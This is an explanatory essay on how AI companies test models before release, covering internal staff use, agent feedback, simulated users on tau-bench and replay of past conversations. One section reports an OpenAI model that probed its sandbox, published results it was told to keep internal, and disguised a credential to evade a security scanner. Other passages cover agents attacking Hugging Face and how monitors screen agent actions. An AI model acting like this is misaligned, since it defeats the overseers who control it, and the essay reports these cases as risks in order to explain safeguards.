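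Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, began as an internal tool. Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, started using his prototype every day at work, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software development. In November 2024, two months after the first prototype, his team gave colleagues a version to try. About 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth. The company then debated whether to release the tool or keep it for itself, and released a public research preview in February 2025, after about three months of internal use.

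The engineers' enthusiasm is good evidence because they seem to have chosen the tool freely. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked whether Cherny was forcing people to use it. Novelty could explain some of the interest in the first five days, but engineers kept adopting the tool for months.

Anthropic calls this practice "antfooding", after its nickname for employees. Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It* describes it as an unfair advantage, since the team can watch hundreds of engineers use the product every day. In Every's *Transcript* of the same interview, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team says her job includes deciding which prototypes staff should try and how good a prototype must be before they try it. Cherny told Fortune (2026) in June that Claude Code now writes all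 of Claude Code, so a fault that slows the tool also slows the people who have to repair it.

OpenAI's engineers use their own coding agent, Codex, in the same way. In October 2025, the company said that almost all of them used it, up from just over half in July, and that Codex reviewed nearly every change to the company's code.

Cursor required Composer, its first agent model, to be one that its own programmers would choose to use. AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, based on a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, says the company first released a prototype called Cheetah. Outside users liked its speed but didn't find it capable enough for their daily work. Cursor then built a benchmark from its own code and development tasks, and aimed for a checkpoint that its developers would use every day to build the product. Learning to use several tools at once and to search code by meaning as well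 as by exact text helped the model reach that goal.

Choosing a model every day is a more demanding test than rating one answer, because a programmer who chooses badly loses working time. But Cursor learned from outside users that Cheetah wasn't good enough. Robinson doesn't say what the staff had thought of it, so the case doesn't show that internal use alone would have been sufficient.

### The scale of internal use in 2026

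Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, all of them self-reported. The first two in the table come from its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The others come from its September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, as reported by Raj in *AI is now building AI*.

| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | More than 80% | May 2026 |
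| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 figure | April to June 2026 |
| AI agents working at any one time on the most-used internal platform | About 30,000 | August 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% | August 2026 |

"Merged" code is code that engineers have accepted into the company's main codebase. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experiments. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had doubted an earlier version of that claim. The 80% figure covers only merged code and may be too low, since the other 20% includes code that other software generated automatically. Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

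Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude works fully autonomously in any area it measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges laboratories have no standard way to measure this.

These numbers show that a developer can collect an enormous amount of feedback without any customers. But the numbers combine two kinds of feedback that differ in speed and in what they measure.

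### Feedback from staff

Employees can report a fault quickly, but they still work at human speed. Someone has to try the new version, notice what is wrong and explain it.

Anthropic also infers feedback from staff behaviour. It tracks how often staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over halfway through a task, and says this rate has fallen steadily for a year. A Claude model also rates each coding session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Part of that rise could come from a change in the mix of tasks. A session that introduced a bug can also count as a success if the engineer didn't notice the bug.

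Engineers may overlook more problems as the amount of code grows. If they merge eight times as much code but spend the same total time on review, each line gets an eighth of the attention. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck.

Asking staff directly can also give inaccurate results. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, and recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. It also cited its own research showing that well-calibrated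 answers to such questions are hard to get.

The bigger limitation is that most of this feedback comes from programmers, who know what a language model is and have colleagues to ask when it fails. They can test whether an agent can work with a large codebase, but not whether a pensioner can follow its advice about a tax form.

A well-known example from outside AI is Google Buzz, a social network that Google added to Gmail in February 2010. Buzz automatically made users follow the people they emailed and chatted with most, and by default others could see that list. About 20,000 Google employees had been able to test the product. A list of frequent contacts probably revealed little among colleagues, but it could expose a Gmail user's doctor, source or former partner. Google changed the feature within days of launch, after many complaints, and conceded that feedback from its staff wasn't the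 same as feedback from Gmail's users.

Staff can also like a model less than the public does. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update that users in the A/B test liked. But when the company later underestimated how much some users would miss GPT-4o, employees who had already switched to newer models were unlikely to warn it.

Developers can reduce the problem by gradually widening the group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic tested new abilities with technical customers through Claude Code before offering them more broadly. Testing with customers exposes the product to other companies' code and habits, but most of the testers are still programmers.

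### Feedback from AI agents

An AI agent becomes a user when it builds on another model's work. One agent might write a function, a second review it and a third call it from a larger program. If the function fails, the third agent's program may crash within seconds, and the developer can record the failure automatically. Thousands of agents can produce such records overnight.

A public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible shows how useful this can be. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each step. The OpenAI model posted its method on the contest's public page. When the company Prime Intellect tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the same contest, Claude found the method, used it in its own entry and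 credited the source. Anyone could check the method's value by counting training steps.

But the step count didn't show that OpenAI had told its model to post the result only in an internal chat, or that the model had published it by getting around restrictions on outside access. An agent that uses another model's output can report that the output worked without knowing how the other model obtained it.

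Agents can also review work before anyone uses it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a substantial improvement on human review alone, since engineers had let those bugs through. But the other two-thirds would still have reached users, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer flags correct code. If the same family of models writes the code, reviews it and judges the session, the models may share the same misconception in all three roles.

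Fast feedback is only as good as the score that AI agents are trying to raise. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. People had written the scoring rules beforehand, so the agents could try one idea after another and compare the results. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But the agents' best method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

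For consumer products, the gap between the score and the real aim is wider. For example, an agent testing a shop's new refund form can confirm that the form accepts the data and returns the right amount of money, but it can't tell whether a worried 75-year-old would give up on the second page. The developer could tell the agent to act like that customer, but the agent would then be a simulated user and might not imitate the customer accurately.

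Agents can replace much of the human testing of whether code runs, a tool accepts a command or a calculation is right. Staff are still needed to judge whether finished work is what an expert wanted. Neither staff nor agents can replace feedback from the public on taste, wellbeing or abuse.

### The model OpenAI paused in 2026

Internal use can also reveal dangerous behaviour while few people have access. In July 2026, OpenAI described a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff were using it on a limited scale, under monitoring, when it did things that none of the company's pre-deployment evaluations had covered.

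Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In the training contest, it had conflicting instructions about where to post its result, and spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. It said, both to the user and in its written reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

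OpenAI paused internal access because of such incidents. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to an unacceptable result. The monitor can stop a session and prompt the user to review it.

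Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then reopened limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks. OpenAI doesn't say how many incidents there were, how long the pause lasted or how many sessions it replayed, so outsiders can't estimate how much risk remains.

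The case supports the argument for internal deployment, because OpenAI found the failures while it could still withdraw the model from everyone who had it. But limited access didn't keep all the effects inside the company. Although OpenAI quickly closed the contest entry, several participants had already seen it and later used the method in record-setting entries. That did little harm, but a model that published confidential data in the same way could do a great deal of harm.

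OpenAI discovered a more serious incident on 20 July, the day it published this account. Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, about a week earlier, according to its technical report of August 2026. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, not doing ordinary work for staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack and says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

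Anthropic's figures show that software now does most of the monitoring of its 30,000 agents. An automatic check reviews every action before it takes effect. In August 2026, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million records a week, so people review about one in every one or two million. The low rate of blocked actions is reassuring only if the check recognises most bad actions, and a simple check can miss something like the OpenAI model's disguised credential.

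### What outsiders can learn

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that internal use escapes most outside scrutiny. Customers, journalists and independent researchers can test a released model, and many safety rules apply only at release. A company could use its most capable system privately for months, including to build the next one, while the public and the government knew little about it. Apollo is particularly concerned that people could lose control of such systems, or that a small group could gain a great deal of power without anyone noticing.

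Keeping a model internal also prevents harm, since criminals and vulnerable people can't use it. The argument for scrutiny is stronger when thousands of agents can access the company's own code and computers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge, but this finding doesn't mean that any did so.

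California's SB 53 was an early law to address internal use directly. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They also have to send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

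The law covers only part of what goes wrong inside a company. If a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, the developer must also report the incident, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer largely decides, at least initially, whether a disguised credential meets that condition. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so the public can't request them, though officials can read them.

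Most public knowledge therefore still depends on what companies choose to publish, which *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls patchy. But OpenAI plans to report regularly on unexpected behaviour by its models, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to check its safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

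Giving outside reviewers access to internal evidence doesn't guarantee that readers will see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

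## Language models as simulated users

A *user simulator* is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with the system under test. A developer could use one to play the worried 75-year-old with the refund form, or a thousand different customers overnight. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid an average of $5.33 for a person's conversation with an AI maths tutor, compared with about 9 cents for a simulated one. But the saving is useful only if simulated users behave enough like real ones. Two studies from 2026 tested this by replacing the simulated users in a widely used benchmark with real people.

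### How developers build simulators

The simplest method is to prompt a general-purpose model with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and the facts a customer would know, such as the order number. The prompt may also describe a persona, such as someone impatient who expects short answers. This method requires no data about real users. However, companies train these models to be helpful assistants, and when the models play users, they tend to write long, polite and complete messages.

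Dou and colleagues added profiles drawn from real conversations. They used GPT-4o to describe what the person in each conversation knew or wanted and how they wrote, including their grammar, message length and way of giving feedback. The simulator received this profile along with the task, but not the person's messages.

A developer can also train a model to simulate users from messages that real users typed. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built such a model, UserLM, from 343,951 conversations in the WildChat collection and described it in *Flipping the Dialogue*. GPT-4o first summarised what each user was trying to do. UserLM then learned to predict the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far, whereas an assistant learns to predict the reply. It also learned when to end a conversation, which assistants prompted to play users rarely do. Software that detects AI-written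 text rated UserLM's messages 80% likely to be human on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's imitations.

GPT-4o scored 57.4% on a set of programming and maths tasks when UserLM played the user, and 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't run the same tasks with real users, so we don't know which score is closer to what GPT-4o would get with them. UserLM also often added requirements, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, which may have made some tasks harder than intended.

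A simulator can act as the user and judge the result, and it can fail at either. Dou and colleagues tested the judging separately by having GPT-4o rate real people's conversations with nine assistants. They compared its average ratings with the people's own, using a rank correlation in which 1 means both put the assistants in the same order. The correlation was 0.83 for maths tutoring and 0.89 for writing documents. When GPT-4o also acted as the user, with the best profile for each task, the correlation fell to 0.77 and 0.70. Unrealistic acting adds error because the judge then rates a conversation a real user might never have had.

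### Running a simulated benchmark with 451 people

τ-bench is a set of customer-service tasks for an imaginary airline and an imaginary shop. A simulated customer asks for something, such as a refund or a different flight, and an AI agent has to find the right records, follow the company's rules and make the change. Software then checks whether the database is in the expected state.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 paid participants from the United States. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, giving 495 conversations with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran the tasks with 31 different simulators and measured how closely each one resembled the participants.

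Their index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four describe the customer's behaviour: communication style, how much information they give and how early, how they ask for or express clarification, and how they react to the agent's mistakes. For each feature of behaviour, the score compares the simulator's average, M, with the people's average, H:

100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H)

For example, people used polite words in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a score of 48. People wrote very short messages 29.0% of the time and GPT-4o 1.0%, which gives a score of 7. Another score measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The last score compares answers to a survey about the agent's work.

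| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Agent's success | Survey | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 93.1 | 97.4 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 70.9 |
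| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 | 69.3 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 84.6 | 67.4 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 78.8 | 75.1 | 59.9 |

The first row compares the groups of people with one another, so 92.9 is a realistic maximum. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, at 76.0.

The simulators were too cooperative. When asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o gave the same facts in full sentences and apologised for not remembering the order number. When the agent opened the wrong booking, a participant repeatedly replied "Wrong reservation", but GPT-4o apologised, asked for help and agreed to a change to that booking.

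The agent had an easier job with most general-purpose simulators than with people, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations compared with 63.6%. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest success rate would see the agent fail in 22.2% of conversations instead of 36.4%, and so underestimate the failure rate by almost 40%.

The simulators also rated the experience more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by more than half the scale for how human the agent seemed, and by 18% of the scale for its overall performance. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

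τ-bench's automatic check also disagreed with the participants. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes failed or only partly successful. The agent's success rates therefore measure how often the database ended up as expected, which is different from how often the customer was satisfied. A simulator could match people perfectly on this measure and still be a poor guide to satisfaction.

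More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. Within the GPT family, newer models generally scored higher, from 58.0 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 70.9 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 13 points higher than the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than Claude Opus 4. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and other current models, which could do better. Their higher scores as assistants are weak evidence that they will.

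Training on real users' messages did not guarantee realism here either. UserLM scored only 61.7 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM and the three other specialised simulators than with people, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions. A lower score for the agent can therefore result from the simulator's mistakes, which is another reason to be cautious about the 57.4% in UserLM's own tests.

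The participants were only pretending to be customers. Someone who pretends to return an air purifier loses nothing if the return fails, and may give up sooner or be less angry than someone who has paid for it. The researchers also had GPT-5 remove conversations where people had followed the instructions poorly. This is reasonable quality control, but it may have removed some of the confusion real customers bring. The gap between simulators and real customers could therefore be larger than the study measured.

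### Errors that depend on the task and the person

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested τ-bench with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. Before the human tests, they ran all 115 shop tasks with different simulators as the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could mistake this difference of about nine points for an improvement in the agent.

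To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five, and each participant did four of them. Simulation underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks, which the agent never completed with simulated customers but completed in 30.8% of conversations with Americans. It overestimated the agent on moderately difficult tasks, where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers but 39.0% of the time with Americans.

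This result is compatible with the inflated success rates in the larger study, which reported an average over all tasks. The 18 tasks here had an average simulated success rate of 50%, by design, while the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with Americans, so simulation was too optimistic on average in both studies. The two studies used different agents, tasks and simulators, so we shouldn't expect errors of the same size.

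The way Seshadri and colleagues grouped the tasks also makes some underestimation inevitable. If the agent's success rate on a task is 0% with simulated customers, it can only do as well or better with people. An agent that really completes a task 20% of the time with simulated customers will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The researchers would then class the task as impossible, and even a perfect simulator would seem to have underestimated the agent. When they told the simulator to be less polite and ran it again, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They see this as evidence that prompts matter, but some tasks would probably have moved without any change to the prompt. The 30.8% success rate may still reflect a real difference between people and simulators, but the size of that difference is uncertain.

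The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. People more often misunderstood the task or left out part of it. A developer who studied only simulated failures might keep improving the agent's database commands when customers needed it to ask clearer questions.

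Simulators also represented some people worse than others. Among Americans, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Across difficulty levels, the simulated success rates were off by an average of 11.7 points for the white speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. Since the researchers selected participants by race and dialect together, the study can't show how much of the difference comes from language.

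Smaller differences between groups are less certain. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, the average error ranged from 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English to 18.9 for Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English. But each group had only about 40 people and around 27 conversations per difficulty level. With samples this small, even a perfect simulator would show an average error of roughly 7 points by chance.

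Telling the simulator where its character lived did not reliably make it more accurate. When Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated customers typical local names and a home city, the average error fell by 7.9 points for India, hardly changed for Nigeria and rose by 8.6 points for Kenya. A developer couldn't have known in advance whether to include these details.

### Where simulation has worked

Simulators do better when the aim is to rank systems. In Dou and colleagues' experiments, 107 people held 909 conversations with nine assistants. Without user profiles, the simulator's ratings correlated with people's at 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for writing documents. The best profiles raised these figures to 0.77 and 0.70. For tutoring, the profile only needed to describe how the person interacted, while for documents it also needed to include their background and preferences.

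A developer might not do so well with a new product. The profiles came from the same conversations whose ratings the simulator had to reproduce, and a new product has no such conversations yet. The ranking was also easier than it may seem, because people gave most assistants similar ratings for writing documents. The exceptions were two weak Phi-3 models, so a simulator could get a good correlation partly by recognising those two. Developers more often have to choose between models with similar ratings.

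*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four versions of a model, and had GPT-4o repeat the experiment in the role of each participant, using information the person had given two years earlier. The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the four versions, but it predicted individuals' choices much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. The simulated users also raised different topics from the real participants and were more influenced by the order in which the answers appeared.

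People can also benefit from an assistant trained with simulated users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant against different simulators and kept everything else the same, including the AI judges that supplied the reward. They then asked 283 people to compare the assistants. The one trained against an ordinary role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained original, which is no detectable improvement. The one trained against a simulator trained on data from WildChat users won 58.1%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points.

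Real people preferred the finished assistant, which is the strongest evidence that simulated users can replace some real ones during development. In automatic tests, the benefits were largest in creative writing, role-play and editing, with no clear difference from the role-playing simulator in maths or coding. Enlarging the WildChat simulator also produced a better assistant, but enlarging the role-playing simulator did not. The UserLM paper reports a similar pattern in how realistically its models wrote. Progress on simulators may therefore depend more on records of real users than on better assistants.

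*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) goes further by teaching the simulator to assess each answer from the user's point of view, so it can also supply the reward. The researchers tested the trained assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. High scores are encouraging but don't show whether people will like the assistant. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, ordinary role-play raised the win rate on WildBench to 55.4%, but people showed no clear preference.

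Other researchers have tried to simulate behaviour outside conversations. Wang and colleagues (2025) built AgentA/B, in which language models given shopper personas use two versions of a website, and demonstrated it with 1,000 simulated shoppers on Amazon. Such tests could reveal a confusing menu before any customer sees it. But Lu and colleagues, cited by Seshadri and colleagues, compared simulated shoppers with records of real shopping sessions and found that the simulated shoppers took substantially different steps from the real ones.

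A comparison between groups of simulated shoppers can be biased even if each shopper is believable. Suppose a shop tests a higher price. In a real A/B test, random assignment would make both groups equally rich on average. But when a prompt includes the higher price, the model may simulate a richer shopper, so the test measures the effect of income as well as price. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) formalizes this problem and cites earlier work by Gui and Toubia, who found signs of it in economic experiments simulated with GPT-4o-mini.

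Language models simulate a person better when they have detailed information about them. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as those people. On a long-running American social survey, the model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, the model gets 68% right. However, opinions on familiar social questions may be easier to infer from an interview than reactions to a product the person has never used.

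### What developers still have to check with people

Running a simulator more often doesn't show that it is realistic. A million simulated conversations give a very precise success rate for simulated customers, but they don't reduce the error caused by those customers' unusual patience. To measure that error, the developer has to compare some of the results with those from real people.

A basic check with real users is affordable. Estimating a success rate near 60% to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 human conversations, which would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices Dou and colleagues paid. The result holds only for the kind of task, person and product tested. Dou and colleagues' study and both τ-bench studies covered only single sessions, so none of them checked predictions about slow outcomes such as whether people keep using a product.

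A check of a simulator against real users can also become outdated. The WildChat users in Suh and colleagues' training data were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. A simulator trained on their messages has learned how people wrote to those models, and may poorly imitate someone who expects an agent to work alone for a day. Every major release can change what users ask for and how much they explain. Cursor's preference for training on real users avoids this problem, and a developer that replays recent conversations at least starts from messages that people wrote.

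An assistant trained against a simulator adapts to that particular simulator, including its mistakes, so an earlier check of the simulator can become obsolete even if users stay the same. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained against role-playing models did much worse with the WildChat simulator. Testing with a simulator not used in training can therefore help reveal this problem, but it can miss faults that both simulators share.

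How accurate a simulator has to be depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose agent A succeeds with 64% of real customers and agent B with 60%. An overly cooperative simulator that adds 12 points to both scores gives 76% and 72%, which overstates both success rates but still ranks A first. Now suppose B relies more than A on customers volunteering their order numbers, so the simulator adds 17 points to B's score instead. B then gets 77% and wrongly appears better. A simulator ranks two agents correctly as long as its errors favor the worse agent by less than the real difference between them.

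The evidence supports using simulators to tell clearly different systems apart, preferably with profiles or training data from real users. It is much weaker for choosing between close candidates, and it doesn't support treating a simulated success rate or satisfaction score as an estimate of the real one. Some simulators came close to human results on τ-bench. MiniMax-M2.5's success rates differed from people's by 8.8 points on average, compared with 6.9 points between groups of people. But its overall index was only 67.4, and the developer would have needed the human results to know which of the 31 simulators to trust.

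Developers can also combine simulated and real users. For example, a simulator could predict each user's reaction before an A/B test, and the company could use the prediction as the earlier measurement in CUPED to reduce the number of users the test needs. The reduction would probably be small for now, since the simulators in *PRISM-X* were poor at predicting individuals. If the correlation between predicted and actual reactions were 0.3, the test would need only 9% fewer users.

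Even an accurate simulator would repeat users' mistakes. In *PRISM-X*, training on people's preferences made the model more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, which people rewarded in the short term. A simulator that predicted those ratings perfectly would also have rated the flattering GPT-4o update highly. To detect the harm, it would have to predict what happened to people later, and developers would need data on those outcomes to train and check it.

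Simulators are least proven at discovering reactions that nobody expected. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks. The simulators missed some kinds of real user behaviour and produced others that real users didn't show. Combining pairs of simulators with different strengths was a first step towards covering more of the range of real behaviour. A developer can use a simulator's output as a list of things users might do, but has to check separately which of them users actually do. For Grok, such a list might have included requests to undress people in photos, but it would not have shown how many users would make them.

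## Replaying past conversations with a new model

A simulated user may not write what a real person would. A developer can avoid this problem by having a new model answer messages that real people sent in past conversations with an old model. However, no user reads or reacts to the new answers. Companies with recommender systems worked on a related problem long before chatbots, when they tried to estimate from old logs how users would have responded to different recommendations.

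### Estimating a new system's results from old logs

Suppose a news site is considering a new rule for choosing its top story. Its logs record clicks only on the stories it actually showed. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such logs to estimate how well a different policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to show, would have done. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, describe a standard method, inverse propensity scoring:

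V = (1/n) Σ rᵢ · I(π(xᵢ) = aᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

V is the estimated click rate and n is the number of visits. For visit i, xᵢ is the site's information about the visitor, aᵢ is the story it showed, and rᵢ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. I is 1 if the new policy π would have chosen the same story and 0 otherwise. p is the probability that the old policy would choose that story for that visitor. Dividing by p gives more weight to choices the old policy rarely made.

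Suppose the site had 1,000 visits from phones and 1,000 from desktop computers. The old policy showed phone users a science story 10% of the time and desktop users a sports story 50% of the time. The new policy would always show phone users the science story and desktop users the sports story. The logs contain 100 phone visits with the science story, which brought 12 clicks, and 500 desktop visits with the sports story, which brought 40. The estimate is (12/0.1 + 40/0.5)/2,000, or 10%. Dividing the 52 clicks by the 600 matching visits would give 8.7%, because most of those visits came from desktops.

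Each phone click counts ten times, so chance has a large effect on the estimate. With 15 phone clicks instead of 12, it would be 11.5%. This noise grows as the two policies become less alike. A company can instead train a model to predict clicks, which gives estimates that are steadier but biased if the model is wrong. Dudík and colleagues' "doubly robust" method starts from the predictions and corrects them with the weighted logs. It gives a good estimate if either the predictions or the probabilities are accurate.

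The approach has worked well for news. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used records of 40 million visits in which Yahoo's front page had shown a randomly chosen story, and kept only the visits where the policy being tested would have picked the same story. With about 20 stories available at a time, that was roughly one visit in 20, or 2 million. The estimated click rate was very close to the real one on each of ten days.

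### Why this fails for long answers

A chatbot can give a vast number of possible answers, so logs of past conversations would contain almost none that match a new model's. If the old and new models agreed on each next word 95% of the time, the chance that they would write the same 300-word answer would be 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in 5 million.

Researchers can instead weight each old answer by how much more or less likely the new model is to write it than the old model was. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested this in *Causal Judge Evaluation* with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five versions of a chatbot, one of them deliberately unhelpful. The method ranked pairs of versions correctly only 38% of the time, or 47% after the researchers stabilised the weights, compared with 50% for guessing. The old model had rarely written the kind of answer that the other versions typically gave, and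 weighting could not make up for those missing examples.

The researchers did much better by having each version write new answers. A cheap language model scored the answers, after the researchers had calibrated its scores against a small sample from a more expensive model. This method put 94% of pairs in the same order as GPT-5's scores did, but the experiment doesn't show that people would have agreed with that order.

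Off-policy evaluation is still useful when a chatbot has few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats each turn as a choice of a tool and a style, and doesn't claim that its estimates of long-term effects are unbiased. *OTROPE* (2026) uses answers with similar meanings instead of requiring identical ones, but so far handles only single exchanges.

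For open-ended conversation, a developer has to choose between old logs, which contain real reactions but only to the old model's answers, and replay, which produces the new model's answers without any reactions to them.

### The five steps of deployment simulation

OpenAI calls its version of replay *deployment simulation*. It announced the method in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

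1. The developer draws a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and removes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer hasn't yet defined.
4. For each known kind, a language model with fixed instructions grades the new answers. The share it flags is the forecast for the new model.
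5. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real answers, and the developer compares the result with the forecast.

The first four steps need no new users, and no user receives any dangerous answers the new model gives. Step 5 still takes time. For GPT-5.4, it covered the second and third weeks after release.

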